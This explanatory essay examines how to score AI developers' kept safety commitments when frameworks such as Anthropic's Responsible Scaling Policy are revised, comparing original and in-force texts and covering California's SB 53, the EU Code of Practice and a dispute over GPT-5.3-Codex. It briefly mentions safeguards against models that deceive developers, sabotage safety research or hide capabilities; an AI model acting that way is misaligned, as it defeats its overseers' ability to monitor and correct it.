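# Scoring kept AI safety commitments when the text has been changed

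## Safety frameworks, their versions and the counting of kept promises

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if the tests give certain results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these documents cover AI that helps people build biological weapons, carries out or assists cyberattacks, or speeds up AI research. Because the companies publish their frameworks, outsiders can compare what a company did with what it promised. But the companies also revise them, and if a company weakens a promise before it has to act on it, a scorer who has only the latest version will not count the original promise as broken.

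### An if-then promise, and how such promises spread

The operative parts of a framework are mostly conditional promises, or if-then commitments. OpenAI's rule for its "High" capability level is a plain example. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's commitment not to deploy such a model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A test result therefore triggers a hold on release. Scoring the promise requires knowing whether a model reached High, whether OpenAI released it, and whether the safeguards were good enough at the time, but only the release is easy to see from outside.

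METR traces the idea of safety frameworks to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year, OpenAI followed with a beta version in December, and Google DeepMind published on 17 May 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, and four more signed later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: the first three, then Naver, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. The last seven all published between 3 and 17 February 2025, the month of the next summit, in Paris, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the twelve frameworks changed.

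Some signatories published no framework for a long time. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has listed seven without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (NVIDIA, also among the seven, did publish). The Seoul promise is easy to score, since a framework either exists or doesn't. The promises inside the frameworks are harder to score, partly because most are voluntary and the company that made them can change them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

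### The developer as author, judge and editor

A developer writes its own framework, uses its own tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and changes the text when it sees fit. Anthropic's first revision is an example. In October 2024 Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy with a review of the first year, which listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It had replaced some autonomy tests without the policy update that the old wording arguably required. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain could not establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 also lengthened the evaluation interval to six months, which Anthropic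 justified by saying that rushing makes tests worse.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the three days, which an outsider would have struggled to find. Outside checks have since become a little deeper. In November 2026 METR published a review based on extensive non-public data from Anthropic, though Anthropic kept the right to redact. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which reported on METR's work, still described AI companies as the main source of detail about the technology's risks.

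Revision is a standard feature of the genre. METR looked for nine common elements across the twelve frameworks and found only three in all of them: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a policy for updating the document. Conditions for halting deployment appeared in nine. Seven of the twelve developers have issued at least two labelled versions, and Zhu's corpus gives these counts and dates:

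| Developer | Labelled versions | First | Latest in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 19 September 2023 | 8 July 2026 |
| xAI | 5 | 10 February 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 17 May 2024 | 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 |
| Naver | 2 | 17 June 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Meta | 2 | 3 February 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 8 February 2025 | February 2026 |

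Anthropic now revises its safety framework much more often. The first two versions came out thirteen months apart, while the last five, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), came out in under five months. The revisions vary widely in size. Version 2.2 of May 2025 amended one footnote, whereas version 3.0 of February 2026 rewrote the whole policy and dropped the company's promise to pause on its own. Counting version numbers also misses some edits, because developers have sometimes replaced a file without renumbering it.

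Most of this rewriting loosens commitments. Of the 306 changes that Zhu traced to an earlier commitment, 230 weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding, using a codebook that Zhu wrote alone.

### One promise, two scores

On 1 March, a hypothetical developer publishes its only promise, "We will not release a model rated High." On 3 June, its testers rate a new model High. On 10 June, the developer publishes a new version in which the sentence reads "We will release a model rated High with safeguards." On 17 June, it releases the model with safeguards.

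Two scorers agree on every fact but reach different scores because they use different versions of the commitment. The first uses the *text in force*, the version that applied on the date of the action. The company did what the version in force on 17 June required, so this scorer records one promise kept out of one. The second uses the *original text*, the wording in which the commitment first appeared. That March version flatly banned releasing High models, so this scorer records a breach, with none kept out of one.

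It helps to consider different things the company could do on 17 June, reading the June sentence as a condition for release rather than a duty to release.

| Action on 17 June | Scored against the original text | Scored against the text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the model back | Kept | Kept |
| Releases it with safeguards | Breach | Kept |
| Releases it without safeguards | Breach | Breach |

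The scores differ only in the middle row, where the company does something that the March wording forbade and the June wording allows. In general, rewording a promise can change a score only through actions that one wording allows and the other forbids, so a scorer who wants to know whether the choice of text matters can check only those actions. When a revision tightens a promise, an action can comply with the original text but breach the text in force.

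The release date also affects the score. Suppose the company had released the model on 9 June, one day before the new version of the framework. The March text would still have been in force, so both scorers would record a breach. But someone who downloaded the framework from the company's website in December and checked the June release against it would record a kept promise, based on a sentence that did not exist at the time of the release. This mistake is easy to make because companies show visitors the current version. Zhu similarly warns that auditors who check conduct only against the latest version unknowingly accept any changes the developer did not announce.

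The example is invented, but Meta made a similar edit. In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, the listed measure for a model at the high-risk threshold was "Do not release". In version 2, from April 2026, it is "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta lists the switch in its change log. The change is less stark than the invented one because the old text already called for mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate, and the new text still bars external deployment unless Meta has strong evidence that the safeguards hold up against attack. Zhu coded the change as a weakening with some strengthening. Zhu compared texts and not releases, so the finding doesn't show whether Meta had such a model.

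### Breach, amendment, weakening, removal, trigger

A *commitment* here is one statement in a framework by which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A *breach* is an action, or a failure to act, that contradicts the particular wording against which someone scores it. The original text of a commitment need not come from a developer's first framework. For example, Anthropic first gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve external reviewers in version 3.2 of its framework, so that version holds the commitment's original text.

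An *amendment* is any change to a commitment's wording between versions. Many amendments, such as renumbering a section or correcting a typo, don't affect what the commitment requires. An amendment is a *material change* if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, the actor responsible, its strength, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence of a result. A *weakening* is a material change that makes the commitment bind less. Microsoft, for example, had promised an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve, and its 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months. The term doesn't imply anything about Microsoft's motives, and a weakening can be sensible. A *pre-emptive weakening* is one that a developer makes, whatever its intent, before an action that the earlier wording would have forbidden. The invented edit of 10 June is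 an example.

A *removed* commitment has no counterpart in the next version or in any companion document. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline, and Zhu found no such duty in version 3.0. A commitment that survives in a companion document is *relocated*. A developer may also take down a promise because it has carried it out. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals from a companion document to the policy, lists an internal red-teaming goal that the company completed on 6 October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, and took down on 19 October. A scorer who compared two copies of the roadmap and counted disappearances would record this completed goal as a loss.

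A conditional commitment is *triggered* once its condition has been met, and until then the developer can neither keep it nor break it. If no model ever reaches High, OpenAI's rule about High models contributes nothing to a tally in either direction. Deciding whether the condition has been met can be the hardest part of the whole exercise. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had to write a formal case on the risk of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, while conceding that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. (It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, under a separate promise.)

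In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorsed Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this determination on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, though it noted uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the report is about a single model and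 the filing is about where the research is heading. A scorer still has to choose when the duties attached to the threshold begin to count, and July and November are both defensible.

In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic specified that "doubling" in the condition meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. It described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, which may be true of what Anthropic had always meant. But Anthropic acknowledged that version 3.0 could be read as referring to productivity, and a reader who took it that way would probably have expected the condition to be met sooner, since researchers can become twice as productive without the rate of progress doubling.

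### Two questions that one percentage runs together

A tally of kept promises tends to end in a single figure that doesn't separate whether the developer did what its text required from whether the text still contains the developer's original promise. A company can ignore a framework it has never changed, or follow each version faithfully while weakening the promises from one version to the next.

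Anthropic's evaluation interval is a small real example. Version 1.0 allowed three months, and Anthropic, by its own account, ran three days over. Version 2.0 allowed six months. Suppose the next round took five months (an invented figure). Anthropic would then have met the deadline in force but missed the original one by about two months. Someone who scored it only against the text in force would report improving compliance, even though the company tested its models less often. Using only the original text would penalize Anthropic for the extension, whatever its reason, without checking whether it met the new deadline.

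## The case for the original text, the text in force, and both

Which text a scorer should use depends on what the scorer wants to find out. The current deadline is enough to check whether Anthropic runs its evaluations on time, but a scorer also needs the old deadline to judge how far Anthropic's deadlines can be relied on.

### Three rules and two variants

| Rule | Text the scorer uses | What the score shows |
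|---|---|---|
| Original text | The wording in which the developer first published the commitment | Whether the developer did what it first promised |
| Text in force | The version that applied on the date of the action | Whether the developer follows its own rules as they stand |
| Two-text score | The original text and the text in force, side by side | How much of the record depends on revisions |
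| Strongest wording | The strictest version in force at any time up to the action | Whether the developer has retreated from its best promise |
| Wording at the start | The version in force when the activity began | Whether the developer changed the rules partway through |

Scoring against the strongest wording is useful when a developer tightens a commitment before loosening it. Suppose a developer promises to test its models every six months, tightens this to every three, and then relaxes it to every nine. If it runs the next tests after five months, it has met both the original deadline and the current one, so even a two-text score records no violation. Only a score against the strongest wording shows that the developer missed the three-month deadline it had dropped. But this rule makes every improvement a permanent minimum, which gives a developer that cares about its score a reason not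 to try stricter promises. It also requires the scorer to rank wordings by strictness, which is often impossible because a revision can loosen one part of a commitment and tighten another.

The text in force when an activity began is a good standard for activities that last for months, such as training a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the company had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Version 3.0 came out on 24 February, so training probably began under version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause. General release came at least two versions later. If the whole project is scored against version 2.2, edits made during the run don't change the standard. But outsiders rarely know when a run began, and a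 developer can still edit the text the day before.

### The case for the text in force

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, published a defence of it. He sees the original policy as a first attempt that people should have expected to change substantially. He argues that AI moves fast, and that a firm promise about the future can oblige a company to do something that turns out to harm safety, or to put effort into one safeguard when another would reduce risk more. He would like people to judge each revision on its merits instead of presuming that looser rules are worse.

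The early frameworks did contain mistakes. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that precise if-then rules worked poorly, partly because it was hard to specify sensible thresholds years in advance. Some of the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. The GovAI researchers Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such a declaration could have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. This matters to scorers because they usually depend on the developer's own declarations to know whether a commitment has been triggered. If a declaration leads straight to a recorded breach of a rule that the developer now thinks unworkable, scorers should expect fewer declarations.

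The learning argument is a good reason to change a rule, but it doesn't settle which wording to score against. A scorer can record a breach of the original text without telling the developer to go back to it. Anthropic's critics mostly accept this. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep the old commitments purely because it made them, if that means a pause that makes no sense.

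If revisions came only from learning, one might also expect more of them to tighten the rules, since a first draft can be too lax as well as too strict. Some do. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, by Zhu's count. Across all twelve revisions Zhu traced, developers also added 173 new commitments. But most changes to existing commitments weakened them. That doesn't prove bad faith, because companies writing the first documents of their kind may have promised too much.

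The other main argument for the text in force is that scoring against the original text can discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one developer makes ten demanding promises, loosens two of them, and then acts in ways that only the looser wording allows. Another developer makes two easy promises and keeps both. Against the original text, the first scores 80% and the second 100%, so the developer that promised more and did more looks worse. Other companies might conclude that they should promise as little as possible. Karnofsky in effect confirms that this can happen when he says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable.

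Scoring against the text in force only partly solves this. The first developer's score rises to 100%, but that just ties it with a competitor that promised almost nothing. The incentive to promise little comes mostly from using a percentage, whichever text the scorer chooses. Reporting how many promises each developer made and how strict they were would help. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) already does some of this by grading the frameworks' contents against 65 criteria.

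Smaller promises would not necessarily be a loss, either. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. On his view, a company that promises too much gains trust it hasn't earned, and a score that discourages this is useful. Ambitions can also fall for reasons other than harsh scoring. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

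### The case for the original text

People make decisions because of promises. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, and that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. By his account, after that assurance fell away, the safety case for Anthropic became its scaling policy, and now the policy's central promise has gone too.

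The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Anthropic and its staff used the impression of firmness to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to hard regulation. In a point-by-point reply, Thomas agreed that the policy played some role in recruitment but thought that talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. He disagreed about regulation because he saw the early commitments as a way to make such rules easier to write into law.

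Most of this evidence is people's memories of private conversations, and many of those people were already critical of Anthropic. Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. But the claim that Anthropic's promises sounded firmer than they were has decent support. Thomas concedes that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than version 3.0 does. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. Williams and Freund, who largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, also say the company failed to correct the impression. It's much less clear how many people took a job, dropped a criticism or changed a policy position as a result.

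Ó hÉigeartaigh makes another point that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. He says the reason to want a commitment is to be able to rely on it in an unfavourable environment. Most of the time a company would do what it has promised anyway, so keeping the promise reveals little. It reveals more when the promise has become a burden, which is also when the company has most reason to rewrite it. If scorers always use the text in force, they will tend to miss these cases.

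Critics sometimes go further and say that a company can't fail a rule that it can rewrite at will. In the February 2025 version of its framework, for example, xAI committed to having external red teams (outsiders who try to break a system) test its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the August version contained only a statement that xAI "may" give external red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI can't breach that statement whatever it does with red teams, so a scorer who uses the August text has no red-teaming commitment to score.

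This is too strong as a general claim, though. Companies do breach their current text, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of evaluations three days late. Rewriting can also take a long time. Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0 about a year before Anthropic published it. Scoring against the text in force catches breaches caused by carelessness or haste, but it can't catch a deliberate departure by a company that changes the text first.

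### Does a reserved right to amend cancel reliance?

Anthropic's policy always allowed the company to revise it, and Habryka doesn't dispute this. He complains that people who raised the point were often dismissed or insulted. In one exchange he cites, someone objected that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the document. Hubinger has since said that he was only describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. Thomas agrees that this quotation is a poor example, although he expects that similar things did happen.

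Hubinger's distinction is reasonable, but a listener could easily have missed it. An employer that reserves the right to change its pension scheme still expects people to consider the pension when they choose a job. New employees who read the terms can't complain that the employer promised never to change the scheme, but they can complain if the recruiter told them it was safe, or if they expected small adjustments and the employer scrapped it. thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, and rejects the idea that dropping the central commitment was a natural development of a living document.

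So a reserved right to amend weakens the case for relying on a promise without removing it. For scoring, I'd draw a modest conclusion.

A breach of the original text shows that the developer departed from its first wording, but to call that dishonest, a scorer needs separate evidence of what the developer told people.

The reliance argument doesn't always favor the original text either. Someone who joined Anthropic in November 2024 would have read version 2.0, with its six-month testing interval, and had no reason to count on the three months in version 1.0. Strictly, the argument supports scoring against whichever version people had read when they made their decision. The original text is a reasonable substitute for that version when a promise stayed the same for years, but a poor one when the developer revised it every few weeks.

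### Notice, board approval and reasons

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a definition of accountability under which outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify its conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences.

Notice helps with the first of these conditions if it comes early enough. In the invented example of the High-rated model, the developer posted the new wording a week before the release, which gave anyone who cared about the old promise time to object. If the developer had posted it on the morning of the release, the notice would have been nearly useless.

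Notice of a change can also be hard to find. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned a 2023 promise about ASL-4, a higher tier in its scale of safeguards. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version history page didn't highlight the change but linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it, so the notice reached only people who opened the PDF.

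Developers sometimes change the text without any notice. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, and two of the nine unlabelled file replacements that Zhu found contained material changes. A fair rule would treat new wording as in force only from the day an outside reader could have learned of it. Otherwise a developer could benefit from an edit that nobody knew about.

Reasons help people judge whether a change was sensible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts weakenings made without a clear justification with Anthropic's version 3.0, which had a long one. But a long justification can still leave out most of what changed. Zhu found that a reader couldn't fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 from Anthropic's account of the revision. The account didn't point to 27 of those 58 even in general terms.

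Board approval slows a company down and makes somebody senior responsible. According to Thomas, Anthropic's employees had been able to see drafts of something close to version 3.0 for at least three months, while thezvi reports that the board approved the changes very shortly before their release. But a board is part of the company, and people who relied on the old wording can't make it explain itself or penalise the company. Approval by a regulator or an independent trustee with the power to refuse would count for more.

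The date of notice, who approved the change and the developer's stated reasons should not affect whether a commitment counts as kept or breached. It's better to record them in a note beside the score. If good reasons could turn a breach of the original text into a kept promise, the scorer would be grading the explanation and the conduct together, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

### Swapping one safeguard for another

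Scoring against the original text makes least sense when a developer replaces a safeguard with one that is at least as good. Suppose a company promises to run a public bug bounty before every release, paying outsiders to find ways around the model's safeguards. It then builds an automated system that finds more weaknesses and stops running the bounty. Under the original text, the company has broken its promise, although its models are at least as safe.

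A scorer could instead ask whether the new safeguard serves the same purpose, but then someone has to decide what counts as equally good. Anthropic has made a similar comparison. Its red-teaming goal, completed in October 2026, called for an internal method that would match or exceed what all its bug bounty participants could find, and the company checked the result against bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the success itself.

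Cases are harder to score when a change replaces one kind of safeguard with another. Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's implied promise to pause and added regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but came to think that these additions help compensate for the loss. thezvi disagrees, arguing that a list of aspirations gives a company much less reason to hold back once doing so requires sacrifice. Both sides agree on the facts, so more careful coding wouldn't settle the disagreement.

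The most defensible approach is to mark the action as a breach of the original text, and to flag it as "substituted" if the replacement was already working when the developer acted and someone other than the developer has found it at least as protective. The scorer can then give the total with and without the flagged cases. Similarly, Zhu's codebook counts changes that both loosen and tighten a commitment as weakenings and marks them as mixed. Leaving them out lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

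### The case for reporting both

Scoring against both texts gives readers information that either score alone would leave out. In the invented example of the ten promises, the result would read "kept ten of ten against the text in force, eight of ten against the original text". Readers can see that two results depend on a revision and check those two.

Reporting both scores also suits the disagreement better than reporting either alone. Habryka thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy and that people should hold it accountable for breaking its word. Someone who uses a single score has to choose between these compatible judgements. With two scores, the breach of the original text stays on the record, and a reader who agrees with Karnofsky can still argue that the change was an improvement.

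The main drawback of scoring against both texts is the extra work. Zhu had to trace 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions and then re-examine hundreds of the results. The amount of work varies a lot between revisions, because a scorer needs to compare the two texts only where the wording changed in substance. Only four of 43 existing commitments changed materially when xAI revised its framework between August and December 2025, compared with 60 of 69 when Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0.

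Developers could make this much easier by keeping the old wording public. Anthropic already does so in its archive of former roadmap goals, which shows each goal as first set, with its original date and target.

The other drawback of scoring against both texts is that it gives no single headline figure. A developer will tend to quote the higher number and its critics the lower one. Scorers can't prevent this, but they can report both numbers in the same sentence and always name the text each is based on. They should also not average the two, since the 90% average in the invented case would measure neither the developer's compliance nor its constancy.

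Not every reader needs both numbers for every purpose.

| Reader | Most suitable rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Text in force | It's hard to penalise a company under rules that no longer applied when it acted, though the regulator should check that it announced the changes |
| Journalist | Both texts, for the promise in the story | Readers need to know what the company first said and whether it changed the rule before acting |
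| Researcher | Two-text score for every commitment, with the two variants as checks | Other people can recompute the results under the rule they prefer |
| Policymaker deciding whether to trust future pledges | Original text, for commitments that have been triggered | It shows how often past pledges survived until they became costly |

The policymaker has the hardest task, because the past is only a rough guide and few commitments have ever been triggered. A company's safety decisions are also evidence, along with its promises. After the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his criticisms of Anthropic, Amodei wrote a reply. According to thezvi, he defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and pointed to several safety decisions that had cost the company money. One was delaying the general release of the Mythos-class models while Anthropic built stronger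 cyber safeguards. Version 3.0 had dropped its references to cyber operations, so Anthropic would probably get no credit for the delay in a tally of commitments. thezvi, too, has more hope for a company that takes a particular stand now than for one that promises to take it later.

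## Which text the law enforces

A regulator has less room than a researcher to choose which version of a commitment to apply, because it can penalise only what the law forbids. California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks since January 2026, and the European Union has a voluntary code with similar duties. Both in effect use the version in force, though neither states this as a rule.

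### What California requires

Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, puts most of its duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, contains four duties that matter when a framework changes:

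- The developer must write a framework, publish it prominently on its website, implement it and comply with it.
- It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate".
- If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows the framework.

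A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same cap applies to misleading statements and to failing to publish a required document. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The act doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, and the justification doesn't have to list each change. Zhu thinks the act requires the wrong document, because a justification explains why a framework changed but an auditor needs to know what changed, and developers' own accounts don't identify most material changes.

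### Why a published weakening protects only later conduct

SB 53 does not specify which version the Attorney General should use, so the answer has to be inferred from how the duties fit together. A court could read the text differently.

The act penalizes a developer for breaking its "own" framework, and doesn't tie that word to a first version or a particular date. It also requires developers to keep updating their frameworks, which would make little sense if the replaced wording still bound them. A developer that makes a material modification has to publish and justify it, but doesn't need permission, and the act has no rule against loosening a commitment. A poor justification doesn't cancel the change. So once new wording applies, the developer has to comply with it instead of the old wording.

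Earlier conduct is different. The violation happens when the developer fails to comply, and the act has no provision that lets a later edit excuse it. The invented developer that rated a model High on 3 June and softened its ban on 10 June shows how this works:

| What the developer does | Wording that applies | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model with safeguards on 9 June and publishes the softer wording on 10 June | March | Violation, which the edit doesn't erase |
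| Publishes the softer wording on 10 June and releases the model with safeguards on 17 June | June | No violation |
| Adopts the softer wording internally on 10 June, releases the model with safeguards on 17 June and publishes the wording on 8 July | Unclear | Depends on whether an unpublished change counts |

The last row is possible because the act allows 30 days to publish a change. The developer could argue that this grace period implies the change already exists before it is published. The Attorney General could reply that the act requires a company to comply with and publish the same document, so an unpublished text isn't yet the framework. A tally that counts new wording only from the day of public notice would record a breach here, so it may be stricter than a court.

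Critics of the developers read the act in much the same way. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, says SB 53 lets a company adopt a plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes him calling this a low floor.

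The act sets a low minimum for what a framework must contain. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties and risks from using models internally. If a company deleted its whole section on internal use, its framework would no longer comply. But it could probably replace a firm rule in that section with a vague one, because the act lists the subjects and lets the company decide how strict to be.

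### Which document is the framework?

A developer can also have more than one safety document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On Gallagher's account, Anthropic is legally bound only by the vague document, because the detailed policy is voluntary.

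If that is right, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy could drop the promise to pause without changing Anthropic's obligations under California law. But the act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so someone could argue that the scaling policy is one too. The rule against misleading statements also applies beyond the compliance document, to what a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk.

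The compliance framework is also hard to score. Zhu found that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check those claims. SB 53 requires developers to publish a modified framework but not to keep the replaced one online. An outsider might therefore know that a legally binding text was in force when a model was released in February 2026 but be unable to read it.

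### The European code

The EU's code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Enforcement of those rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to implement the measures in their frameworks. Every update needs a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. Signatories must give the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update, which happens after the company's own approvals.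 They must also assess the framework at least every 12 months from putting a model on the market, and sooner after events such as a serious incident that undermines the framework.

That assessment covers whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company followed it. The second part must include any instances of non-adherence since the last assessment, with reasons. The Code doesn't specify which version of the framework to use when the text has changed in between. The better reading is to check each action against the version that applied on its date, as in California, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating risk. Checking the whole year against the latest wording would serve that aim badly, since a signatory could leave out breaches of sentences it had since replaced.

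Under California's law, the public gets the changed text, but up to 30 days after the change. Under the Code, the regulator gets the full text within five business days, but the public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The regulator may also get the text too late to act before a release. If the invented developer confirmed its edit on 10 June, it could send the new text to the AI Office on 17 June, the day of the release.

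The provision that requires a signatory to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market might have prevented this. If that deadline covered updates, the edit of 10 June would have come a week too late. But the deadline appears in the measure on creating a framework, not the one on updating it.

### Is there a floor in Europe?

The Code limits to some extent how far a signatory can weaken its framework. An updated framework must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A signatory must also set measurable risk tiers, defined in terms of model capabilities, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. So a signatory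 couldn't delete cyber risk from the framework it gives to the AI Office, even if it deleted it from a separate voluntary policy.

The minimum requirements are firmest on security. For example, the Code calls for checks at least every six months on who and what has access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company may depart from a listed measure only if its alternative achieves the same objective.

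The minimum requirement for deployment is much looser. A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it writes and must justify its own criteria for "acceptable". A change like Meta's, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", would not automatically fall below that minimum, because the company could argue that the mitigations keep the risk acceptable.

The Code does not require a new version to be as strict as the one before. A company that had promised more than the Code demands could cut those promises back to the Code's minimum and still comply.

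### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Using the text in force also assumes that people can agree on what it requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. The model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, describes this as OpenAI's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was applying the rating as a precaution.

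Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The group reads the framework as also requiring safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. These would guard against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release. Nolan describes a public allegation and mentions no formal complaint to the state.

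OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had put this explanation in the system card. It said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

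The critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out the autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led public benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

If the commitment requires the safeguards for any model rated High, and OpenAI did leave them out, the release was a breach however autonomous the model was. If the commitment requires them only when the model is also autonomous, the release was a breach only if the model had that autonomy, which OpenAI can't measure directly.

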